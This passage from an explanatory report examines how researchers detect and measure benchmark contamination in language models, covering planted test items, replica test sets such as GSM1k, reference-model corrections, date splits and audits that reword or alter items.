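The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. Its two copies scored equally on unseen items after five passes, and more than half of the later gap arose because the clean copy got worse. The researchers also found no equivalents of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so they used the rate for simple programming exercises. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if MuSR's puzzles were as common in that data as those exercises.

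### When unseen items improve too

If someone published the contaminated Qwen3 model's score on all of MuSR, it would be inflated by about 11.6 points relative to the clean model's, because half the items gained 13.2 points and the other half gained 9.9.

Suppose an auditor has no clean copy and instead compares the contaminated model's scores on seen and unseen items. The spillover cancels out, leaving only the extra 3.3 points on the seen half, or about 1.7 points of inflation averaged over the whole benchmark. Counting the spillover would raise that estimate to 11.6 points.

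Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, do not correct for gains on unseen items because they count them as generalization. That is reasonable if the model has become better at the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, which a second benchmark for the same skill can help to check. When Olmo 3 trained on rewritten MBPP items, its score on HumanEval also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so it had probably learned some programming. After the MuSR training, its score on a set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the gain was confined to MuSR. But Olmo 3 scored near chance on these puzzles, and Qwen3 improved on them a little.

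It seems best to count the whole difference from the clean model as inflation, and to report the spillover and the change on a related benchmark next to it. A reader who only wants a model that solves puzzles like MuSR's can then add the spillover back.

Training on leaked test items does not always improve performance on unseen items from the same benchmark. In the Hubble models, the only such improvements were small gains on one trivia test and in some versions of HellaSwag. Performance on unseen items got worse on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to. Including paraphrases of MMLU questions in pre-training did not teach a model to answer the originals. Hubble's items were a tiny part of pre-training and came without worked reasoning, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues used concentrated fine-tuning with full explanations. Either difference could explain why the results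 differ, but no experiment has yet tested them separately.

### Correcting a score with planted items

Wei and colleagues propose that developers plant test items in their own models as a matter of routine, which they call spiking. The planted items show what a memorized item looks like in that particular model, and the developer uses this to correct the score on the rest of the benchmark:

*corrected score = average of [ p · c + (1 − p) · y ]*

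For each item, *p* is the estimated probability that the model saw it in training, *c* is the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it, and *y* is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if not. A correct answer with *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.4 counts as (0.9 × 0.4) + (1 − 0.9) = 0.46 of a point.

Dropping the suspicious items is simpler, but if difficult items are more likely to leak, the remaining test is too easy. In simulations with the Hubble models, ten planted examples were enough to calibrate *p*. Estimating *c* took far more data, and items the model had seen only once were hard to tell from clean ones.

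### Giving every model the same preparation

Researchers can plant contamination only if they control the training data. A related design compares finished models that prepared for a benchmark to different degrees, by giving all of them the same preparation before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it to trace newer models' lead over older ones to training on similar tasks. After the same preparation, old and new models followed the same curve relating MMLU scores to pre-training computation. The shared preparation also removed most cases of "emergent behavior", in which an ability seems absent in small models and then appears suddenly in larger ones. On MMLU, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller model size once the small models had practised the format.

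The design depends on suitable practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that MMLU's practice set is largely reading comprehension and that some mathematics competitions have no practice set. When they fine-tuned one model on four different collections of reasoning examples, its accuracy on a 500-problem selection from MATH varied by more than 16 points.

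Their alternative trains the model on the benchmark's own questions, starting with a single question whose answer is known. The model then attempts each remaining question many times, and training rewards its most frequent answer, right or wrong. Before this training, models fine-tuned for reasoning beat their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 27 points on average. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, although models trained on the output of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a lead.

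Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning were actually gains in familiarity with the task. But their treatment is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the base model may have quickly learned what the other models had learned earlier. In that case, the earlier gains were real but achievable with little training. Wang and Heckel did rule out that the models had merely memorized the treatment questions, since the models did almost equally well on questions left out of the treatment.

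However, a model that has memorized the test answers may still reproduce them after all the models have had the same practice. This design therefore estimates the advantage from training on similar tasks, but provides little evidence about exposure to the test itself.

### From small models to frontier models

Larger models need fewer copies of a test item to memorize it. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on seven billion tokens, four copies of the test items added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest's. But larger models are also trained on more text, which dilutes the leaked items. *The Contamination Paradox* combines these two effects by saying that memorization depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorizing the test can reduce its training loss).

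Whether a frontier model trains on enough text to forget leaked test items depends on the model. Bordt and colleagues' small model forgot the leak after training on five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount for its size. The 405-billion-parameter version trained on about as many tokens, which is less than twice the Chinchilla amount for its size.

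A bigger gap in the evidence is that none of these studies planted test items in a long run of reinforcement learning. Bordt and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues and the Hubble researchers planted theirs in pre-training, and Spiesberger and colleagues in fine-tuning. For most leading models, reinforcement learning now comes near the end of training, when there is little time left to forget the items. Frontier models can also do much more with a worked solution than a model that solves 0.04% of MATH, so spillover may be larger in them.

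The direction of these effects is therefore a better guide than their size. Scores rise when test items are repeated more often, leak later in training, or are followed by less new text. But "12 copies add 30 points", measured on a model with 1.6 billion parameters, is not a reliable estimate for one several hundred times larger. A frontier developer could measure these effects in its own models by planting test items in a training run it already planned to do. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, have already put marked text into their training data to study what the model memorizes.

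## Writing new items to match an old benchmark

Outsiders who cannot plant test items in a model's training data can instead write a replica, a set of new items that match an old benchmark in content and difficulty. They then compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the match is good and the new items have stayed private, a clearly higher score on the old items suggests that the old score is inflated. Matching the two sets takes most of the work, because a replica that is slightly too hard produces the same gap in a model that has seen neither set.

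### The ImageNet replication

The method comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the test images of ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, for almost ten years, and some of their progress might have been specific to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this by repeating the original procedures to build new versions of both test sets, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For ImageNet, they took candidate photos from Flickr, as the original team had, and used only those uploaded in a similar period. They then paid online workers to select the images that showed the right object.

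Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the two accuracies (in percent) followed a straight line:

*new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2*

A model that scored 60% on the old images would score about 46% on the new ones, a loss of 13.6 points, while a model that scored 80% would lose only 11.4. If tuning on the test had caused the drop, the later, better models should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, but they could not rule out inflation that had raised every model's score by the same amount.

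They also sketched why harder images would leave the order intact. Suppose each model has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. Then, under a simple assumption about how skill and difficulty combine,

*accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )*

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A higher *μ* lowers everyone's accuracy, but a model with more skill still comes out ahead. A stable ranking is therefore no evidence that two test sets are equally hard.

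The labelling step had a large effect. At least ten workers looked at each candidate image, and its selection frequency is the share who picked it. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same candidates, using a different selection rule for each. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
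|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any image with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contained correctly labelled images of the same kinds of object, yet accuracy differed by about 14 points between them.

### How much of the fall was a harder sample

The main result came from the first of these sets. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this set was not a fair match, though it looked like one, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is.

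They use coins to explain the problem. One pile contains trick coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. Their records match those of the trick coins, but in the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time. The candidate images from Flickr were probably less recognisable on average than ImageNet's, which had already been through a selection. Some of them matched an ImageNet image only because the ten workers who judged them happened to recognise them more often than other workers would have.

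Engstrom and colleagues use a simplified version of the process to calculate what share of the replica has the intended distribution. With their example settings, the share is *n*/(*n* + 4) for *n* workers per image, and the rest of the replica looks like the unfiltered candidates. The share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40, and no finite number of workers gives a perfect match.

They then showed the real images to 40 new workers each. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the replica's images had 80.7%, although the first study had put the replica slightly ahead. After they corrected for this difference, the accuracy drop on ImageNet shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, with an error margin of 1.5. So about 8 points of the drop came from the replica being a harder sample. The other 3.6 could come from overfitting to the old test or from some further difference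 between the sets.

The same bias can affect any replica that researchers match on a noisy measurement, including human solve rates. Researchers can remedy this by using one group's results to choose the items and then measuring both sets again with a different group.

### Building GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da et al., 2024) applied the method to language models with GSM1k, a 1,205-problem replica of GSM8K. Its construction is still a good template.

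1. Recover the writing rules. GSM8K problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and nearly all the answers are positive whole numbers.
2. Recruit comparable writers. Paid annotators wrote the new problems without help from language models. Each saw three GSM8K problems as examples.
3. Match the number of steps. The researchers estimated how many operations each GSM8K solution takes and asked the writers for new problems in the same proportions.
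4. Check the answers. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 survived this check and a final quality review.
5. Match the size of the answers, since models make more mistakes with large numbers. The new answers tended to be slightly too large, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems.
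6. Test whether people can tell old from new. Nineteen annotators saw groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for spotting the new one. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance.
7. Compare human solve rates. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.
8. Keep the new set private. The researchers promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, and kept a few spare problems out of the set in case the others leaked while they were testing commercial models.
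9. Run both sets under identical settings. Every model got the same prompt for both, with five worked examples from GSM8K's training portion. The researchers also raised the default limit on answer length, which had been cutting some models off.

The human checks are weaker than they look. If the 1,205 attempts were independent, random guessing would land at least this far from 20% about one time in nine, so the result in step 6 is compatible with no visible difference between the sets. But the solve-rate test had only 14 participants, and the margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 problems either way, so GSM1k could be noticeably harder or easier than GSM8K without the difference showing up in this test. The researchers also tested two models trained on data from before 2021, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and found little difference between the sets, but both models are so weak at arithmetic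 that a moderate difference in difficulty would barely change their scores.

### Reading the GSM1k gap

Models scored up to about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most Mistral models lost accuracy at nearly every size, while the frontier models of mid-2024 showed little or no gap. Even the models with large gaps had learned some arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

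Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the frontier models' results. The models' developers may have kept test data out of training more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers favour the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. There was also little room for a gap, since a model that would score 95% without exposure to the test data can gain at most 5 points from it.

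If memorization caused the gaps, the models with the largest gaps should also assign the highest probability to the text of the GSM8K test. The link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. (The paper's abstract gives the same number as a squared correlation, which would be a stronger link.) Some models didn't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model further trained on mathematical reasoning, had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a handful of GSM8K items in the training data, assigned the test a high probability but had almost no gap.

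The gap therefore measures more than memorised items. *Excess Separability* points out that it could also come from adaptation to GSM8K's style or from an imperfect match between the two sets. As an easy check on the match, the paper proposes training a simple classifier to tell the sets apart from their text alone, without using the model under audit. The classifier may detect regularities that the 19 annotators missed. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that small differences in how researchers build two data sets can be enough for such a classifier to separate them.

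A benchmark's creators can avoid the need to write matching items later by holding back a random part of the test when they publish it. The held-back part will differ from the rest only by chance. Recht and colleagues would have preferred such a set but knew of none for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

Since 2024, researchers have found much more direct evidence that GSM8K has leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test items and their solutions word for word, without having them in its prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 0.8%. An auditor would still need a comparison such as GSM1k to estimate how many points this exposure added to a model's score.

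For programming, *BenchChecker* (2026) reports a trend similar to the frontier result on GSM1k. Removing items identified as contaminated from SWE-bench Verified changed success rates by 42.5% for models from 2023 but only 5.2% for models from 2025. This may mean that newer models generalise better, as the study concludes, but a model that had seen the entire benchmark would also do about as well on the remaining items as on the removed ones. OpenAI found in 2026 that models could reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes from memory.

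New items replicate an old benchmark only if they match the old ones. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks that its creators wrote from scratch and never submitted to the public projects the tasks concern. Its scores are therefore less likely to be inflated by contamination than those on an old public benchmark. But if a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 60% on DeepSWE, the gap may be due only to DeepSWE's tasks being harder.

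### Correcting for difficulty with reference models

*ConStat*, the method of Dekoninck and colleagues, does not require the two sets to be equally hard. It uses other models to estimate how scores on the new set translate into scores on the old one. Here is an invented example with five reference models.

| Reference model | New set (%) | Old set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 26 |
| B | 35 | 42 |
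| C | 50 | 58 |
| D | 65 | 72 |
| E | 80 | 85 |

Suppose the model under audit scores 50% on the new set and 67% on the old one, a raw gap of 17 points. Judging by the reference models, a model that scores 50% on the new set should score 58% on the old one, so the estimated inflation is 67 − 58 = 9 points.

With real data, *ConStat* sorts the reference models' scores on each set separately, pairs scores of the same rank, and fits a smooth curve through the pairs. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of both the reference models and the test items. The estimate therefore accounts for the chance that a different panel of models would have given a different curve.

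Contaminated reference models usually make the estimate too low. If a leak had raised model C's score on the old set from 58% to 62%, the curve would predict up to 62% for the audited model, and the estimate could fall from 9 points to 5. If every reference model had gained 9 points from a leak, the estimate would be zero. *ConStat* therefore measures inflation relative to the reference models, which is enough to compare models but not to find out what any of them would have scored on a clean test.

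Dekoninck and colleagues checked for contaminated reference models by testing each of their 20 models against the other 19. They removed Mistral-7B-v0.1 from the panel because it scored 8.25 points higher on GSM8K than expected from the other models' scores. They kept Llama-3-70B, which scored 6.6 points higher than expected on ARC, because they preferred missing some contamination to flagging clean models. This check cannot detect inflation that the whole panel shares.

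They validated the method on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on half of a benchmark, using either the original questions or rewordings. Its estimates closely followed the measured effect (*r²* = 0.94). However, they measured the effect as a model's score on the leaked half minus its score on the other half, so the measurement leaves out any spillover to the other half. The estimate leaves it out too.

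The choice of new set also affects the estimate. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write about 1,000 new items per benchmark, which is much cheaper than hiring annotators. But a model probably does better on questions it wrote itself, so such a set is unsuitable for auditing that model. When they used MathQA as the comparison for GSM8K, Phi-2 appeared to have 36 points of inflation. They suspect that most of this came from the format. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning before answering, whereas their MathQA test required an immediate choice between options, and Phi-2's training had focused on reasoning. Reference models correct for a difference in difficulty that affects all models in the same way, but not for a skill that helps on only one of the sets.

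### Splitting a benchmark by date

Some benchmarks are built from material that is published regularly, such as yearly examinations or bug reports. An auditor can test for contamination in these without writing new items, by comparing a model's score on items from before its training cutoff (the date its training data ends) with its score on later ones.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a yearly competition for high-school students, is a popular source of new items. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human participants' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected from this comparison, and QwQ-Preview exceeded its expected score by far more. The researchers took this as strong evidence that AIME 2024 had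 leaked.

Without such a correction, a date split is hard to interpret. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B averaged 40% on AIME questions from 1983 to 2024 and 1% on those from 2025. Such a steep drop is consistent with contamination, but the older questions span four decades and may be easier. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model scored 58.5% on the old questions and 36.7% on the 30 new ones. The paper attributes the drop mostly to harder questions, because the model reached a conclusion less often on the new ones but was always right when it did. This doesn't rule out contamination, since remembering part of a solution could also help a model reach a conclusion.

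New items can also be easier than the old ones. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) tested models on repairing compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on bugs from after the models' release than on older bugs. The paper notes that the later bugs may have included fewer hard ones. If so, a leak that raised scores on the older bugs could have gone unnoticed.

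*ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that fix several bugs in the same software, has a more recent split that groups results by how old the bug report was when the model came out. These are the success rates in the setting where agents did best.

| Age of the bug report at the model's release | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 46.7 |
| 1–2 years | 53.2 |
| 2–4 years | 56.5 |
| Over 4 years | 65.9 |

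Older reports have had more time to spread through training data, so the 19-point difference could reflect contamination. But the bugs come from several collections, and average success on a collection ranges from 41.4% to 74.4%. If the easier collections contain older bugs, they would produce the same pattern. The groups also contain different mixtures of models. A report from early 2022 counts as over four years old only for a model released in 2026, so the last group leans towards the newest models, which are probably the strongest.

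Cutoff dates are also uncertain. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that a developer's stated cutoff is not a list of the documents in the training data. The study had GPT-4.1 predict research topics for periods before and after the model's stated cutoff. The share of cases with a correct prediction among the top five was 1.6 percentage points higher for the earlier periods, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. According to the study, this does not show that contamination added at most 8.5 points, because the interval covers only chance variation and the two periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

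When cutoffs are uncertain, evaluators can try many dates. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of competitive programming problems, plots the average score on all problems from a given year onwards and moves that year forward to check for a sudden drop. The curves for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, changed only gradually. But each point averages over all later years, which smooths out sudden changes, so this method could easily miss a moderate leak.

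An item published after the cutoff may not be new. Balunovic and colleagues found that eight AIME 2025 problems had appeared online in a similar form before the competition. A model could have been trained on those earlier versions, which would raise its score on the supposedly clean items and make the gap between old and new items too small.

A second model with an earlier cutoff can help separate exposure from difficulty. Suppose model A's training data ends in January and model B's in June. Neither model can have seen items from after June, but B may have seen those from between the two dates. If A scores 50% on the items from between the dates and 46% on the later ones, its 4-point drop measures how much harder the later items are. If B drops from 66% to 54%, the other 8 points of its 12-point drop are an estimate of how much exposure inflated its score on the earlier items. This assumes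 that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is most plausible when their scores are close.

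## Rewording or altering the original items

A good replica is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 448 questions of GPQA cost more than $120,000 to produce. An auditor can avoid most of that cost by changing the existing items instead. Rewording an item keeps its numbers, facts and answer, while altering it changes the requirements, numbers or starting material, and therefore the correct answer.

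Rewording a problem and changing its numbers detect different kinds of memorization. Suppose an auditor rewords the problem about Nadia's rolls so that Omar has 7 boxes of 6 pencils and hands out 15. A model that has memorized only the exact text may fail on this version, but a model that has memorized the answer, 27, along with the facts of the problem will still get it right. If the auditor instead changes the number of bags from 7 to 9, the answer becomes 39 and both models will get it wrong.

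Wrong answers to altered items can also reveal contamination. If an alteration changes the right answer from 27 to 39 and a model still often answers 27, it is probably recalling the original, since few arithmetic slips would produce that number. But recalling old answers can also make the gap between scores on the two versions larger than the inflation caused by the leak. Suppose a model would score 60% on both versions without contamination. A leak raises its score on the originals to 75% and lowers its score on the altered items to 50%, because it sometimes gives the old answers. The gap is 25 points, but the inflation is only 15. With reworded items, the gap tends to underestimate the inflation, because remembering the original can help the model on both versions.

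### The CleanScore procedure

Opoku and Banahene designed CleanScore, which audits models by rewording test items, for auditors who know only whether each answer was right. They drew 200 random items each from GSM8K and ARC, and had a language model from a different family than the audited models write two new versions of each item. For GSM8K, it changed the names, objects and sentence structure. For ARC, it reworded the question but not the answer options. A script checked that the numbers and answers were unchanged.

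Each model answers the original and both rewordings. With *Y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the difference for a single item is

*D = Y(original) − ½ · [Y(rewording 1) + Y(rewording 2)]*

A model that gets the original and one rewording right has *D* = 0.5 on that item. The observed gap is the average of *D* over all items. Because the method compares each item only with versions of itself, it doesn't matter that some items are harder than others.

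To estimate the ordinary gap between originals and rewordings, Opoku and Banahene wrote a control bank of 60 arithmetic problems and 40 science questions that had never been public. Each item has a first version in the benchmark's style and two rewordings made by the same rules. The ordinary gap may differ between the control bank and the benchmark, so the auditor also chooses an allowed mismatch *r*, the largest plausible difference.

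Suppose the observed gap lies between *L* and *U*, and the control gap lies between *L*c and *U*c. The sensitivity interval for the exposure effect then runs

*from L − Uc − r to U − Lc + r*

The lower end combines the smallest observed gap with the largest ordinary gap, and the upper end does the reverse. For example, suppose the observed gap is 1 to 7 points, the control gap is −2 to 3, and *r* is 2. The lower end is 1 − 3 − 2 = −4, and the upper end is 7 − (−2) + 2 = 11. The observed gap's whole range is above zero, but the exposure effect could be anything from −4 to 11 points, so the auditor cannot say that a leak raised the score.

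That interval is 15 points wide. The observed gap contributes 6 of them, the control gap 5 and the allowed mismatch 4. Testing more benchmark items shrinks the first part and writing more control items shrinks the second, but neither changes the third. The auditor therefore has to justify *r* by argument, and should choose it before seeing any results. Opoku and Banahene reported intervals for five values from 0 to 10 points and used 2 as their main one. If *r* is too small, the interval can miss the true effect. In a simulation with a true mismatch of 5 points, the interval contained the true effect 44.5% of the time with *r* = 0, 93.1% with *r* = 2.5 and almost always with *r* = 5.

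They then audited five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, OLMo-2-7B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The ten gaps, one for each model on each benchmark, ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. They reached the same conclusion after rerunning GSM8K with a longer answer limit and ARC with another scoring method.

These results rule out less than they seem to. In four of the ten cases, the upper end of the interval for the observed gap was about 5 points or less, but in two it was around 20. It was that high because the model did equally well on the original and the rewordings of nearly every item, and the researchers use a more conservative interval when so few items show a difference. The sensitivity intervals were 23 to 44 points wide, mostly because the control banks were small. In simulated audits with a real ten-point advantage,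 the claim rule flagged it only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% on ARC.

### The part of a leak that rewording misses

A larger control bank would make the audit more precise, but it would not solve the problem in the positive controls, where most of the gain from leaked GSM8K items carried over to rewordings. In these experiments, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples, including 100 GSM8K items in their original wording, and repeated the training with four random seeds. The table shows how many points each model gained on the leaked items, relative to 100 unleaked items.

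| Model | Leaked wording | Unseen rewordings | Gap an audit would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

An audit that compares originals with rewordings would miss, on average, 19.2 of the 25.2 points, or 76%. The 95% interval for this share runs from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means the leak helped more on the rewordings than on the wording the model had seen, as it did for StableLM. An audit of that model would find a gap in the wrong direction, even though the leak had raised its accuracy by 18 points. More training runs would do little to narrow the interval, because every run uses the same 200 items.

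The researchers also ran the complete audit on one contaminated copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with half of the 200 items leaked. Its observed gap rose from −2.5 to +0.8 points, but the claim rule did not flag it.

More thorough rewording removes more of the accuracy gained from a leak, at least on multiple-choice questions. For ARC, Opoku and Banahene made a further set of rewordings that changed the answer options as well as the question. The leak raised StableLM's accuracy by about 50 points on the ordinary rewordings but by only about 20 on the new ones (18 to 24 over four training runs). The remaining 20 points can't come from recognizing a string of text. However, a language model drafted and screened the new items and no person has read them, so some may have a second correct option.

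A developer could also pass the audit by training on reworded test items. In an earlier test with two very small models, training on the original items widened the score gap between originals and rewordings by 2.0 points in one model and 4.3 in the other, though only the 2.0-point increase was clearly above zero. Training on rewordings of the same items did not widen the gap in either model.

### Why rewording removed the whole gain on MATH

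When Schaeffer and colleagues leaked MATH in pre-training, by contrast, the gains disappeared on reworded problems, so comparing scores on the original and reworded problems would have revealed the leak's entire effect. Both groups kept the original numbers and answers in their rewordings, so the difference in results probably comes from the models, the training or how the researchers measured the gain.

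The length of the solutions is probably not the main reason the models failed on the reworded problems. A long MATH solution, which can run to almost 2,000 tokens, is easy to get wrong from memory, but some solutions are only 15 tokens long. If length were the main obstacle, the models should have solved at least some of the problems with short solutions, yet no model solved more than 2 of the 5,000 reworded problems (0.04%).

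The stage of training differed too. Opoku and Banahene's leak came in a short fine-tuning run, where the leaked items made up a tenth of the examples and no later training diluted them. Dilution and the other factors in *The Contamination Paradox* affect how much a model memorizes, but the heavily contaminated MATH models had memorized the test well and still could not use what they had memorized when the wording changed. Fine-tuning may produce more flexible memory than pre-training, but these two studies can't establish that because they also used different models and benchmarks.

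A third possibility is that the GSM8K gains came partly from something other than memory. Fine-tuning damaged the models' general arithmetic, and OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on items that had not leaked. Much of its 46-point gain was therefore protection from that loss, and a retained skill works in any wording, whereas the MATH models had no such skill to lose. This explanation may account for some of the effect, but probably not most of it. The other three models gained an average of 18.3 points on the leaked wording and 13.6 on the rewordings, so the hidden share is still 74% without OLMo-2-1B, although Qwen2.5-1.5B also lost 9 points on its unleaked items.

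Model ability seems the most likely explanation. The MATH models were too small to do competition mathematics, whereas two of the GSM8K models could already solve nearly half of the arithmetic problems. A model with that ability can understand a reworded problem well enough to connect it with one it has seen. It may also have learned from a leaked solution how to handle a step it used to get wrong. Researchers could test this explanation by leaking the same items at the same stage of training into models of increasing size and seeing at what size the gain starts to carry over.

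If ability is the reason, the hidden share could be at least as large in frontier models as in these small ones. An auditor who finds no gap between original and reworded items should then say only that the exact wording gives the model little advantage.

### Dose, rankings and updated benchmarks

Rewording can still detect a heavy leak. Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalysed the answers of 74 copies of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with known contamination. According to Opoku and Banahene, the study measured the score gap between original and reworded items and corrected it with a clean base model. The gap grew with the amount of contamination, reaching 18.7 points when the test set had leaked. It was −1.2 points for copies trained only on the benchmarks' official training portions, so legitimate training did not produce a false positive. When the leak consisted of reworded items, the gap was −9.1 points,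 so a strongly negative gap can also be a warning sign.

Xiao and Cheng also conclude that contamination rarely reorders leaderboards, but this needs qualifying if it depends on the same gap. In the four GSM8K models, the gap ranged from −3 to 10 points, while the full gain from the leak ranged from 12.5 to 46. Two models with the same gap could therefore have scores inflated by very different amounts, and correcting for the gap would not put them in the right order.

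Some researchers reword benchmarks to replace them with cleaner versions for testing later models. Sun and colleagues compared 20 ways of doing this on five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They first ran three contamination detectors on 14 candidate models and kept only those that passed every check. They then contaminated each model both mildly, with one training pass over the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other examples, and intensively, with three passes over the benchmark alone.

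They judged each updated benchmark on two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the old and new versions. Resistance is the share of updated questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. An unchanged benchmark has perfect fidelity, while a test on a different subject might have high resistance but would no longer measure the same thing. These are some of the results for MMLU after mild contamination.

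| Change to the questions | Fidelity (%) | Resistance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 88.2 |
| Typing errors | 92.7 | 88.3 |
| Synonyms | 93.5 | 88.8 |
| Six kinds of rewording combined | 68.6 | 90.1 |
| New questions on related facts | 65.5 | 97.1 |

Sixteen of the 20 methods were meant to preserve the questions' meaning, and none of them had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged benchmark on all five tests. The other four, which changed the meaning, improved resistance on both benchmarks where the researchers tried them, but a clean model's results changed on a quarter to a third of the questions.

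Low fidelity can mean that a question has become harder or that its answer is now wrong. One method turned a question about the products of a simple chemical reaction into a request to compare that reaction with others of its type. Another was supposed only to reword a TruthfulQA question about the voting age, but it accidentally added that the election was in the United States, which made the original answer incorrect. An auditor can use a control bank to correct for an average change in difficulty, but someone has to read the items to find errors like this one.

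Resistance is also an imperfect measure of memorization, because every result that changes after fine-tuning lowers it, whatever the cause. If fine-tuning makes a model worse at arithmetic in general, resistance falls even on problems the model has never seen in any form. On GSM8K, resistance after mild contamination was between 74% and 77% for every kind of rewording, and 75% for the unchanged test. Sun and colleagues had no unleaked questions for comparison, so they could not show how many of the changed results, about a quarter of the total, came from such general changes.

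One result suggests that the best kind of rewording depends on what the model has memorized. RepliQA's questions are about invented people and places. Translating them into Chinese raised resistance from 70.9% to 96.6%, with a fidelity of 96.2%, whereas translating them into Chinese and back into English made almost no difference. Fidelity was probably high because clean models could answer few of these questions in any language. The contaminated models had learned the invented facts in English and apparently could not retrieve them in Chinese. On GSM8K, where a model can work out the answer, translation into Chinese did not raise resistance.

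### Altered programming tasks

Altering the items avoids much of this problem, because a remembered answer is no longer correct. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which applies this idea to coding agents. They changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Some changes were small, such as requiring lowercase filenames. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they sharply reduced the scores of many agents.

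*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models run on the researchers' own computers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. Each model had four attempts at every original task but only two at every altered one, which makes the altered scores less precise but does not bias them. Variation between attempts accounts for at most about 8 points in either direction, so both drops are probably real for these 89 tasks.

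The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to specific benchmarks, and they treat the drops as a sign of benchmaxxing, not as evidence that test items had leaked. DeepSWE's design makes some other explanations less likely. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's agents normally work without internet access, so they can't look up a solution, and its graders check what the finished program does instead of comparing it with a particular solution.

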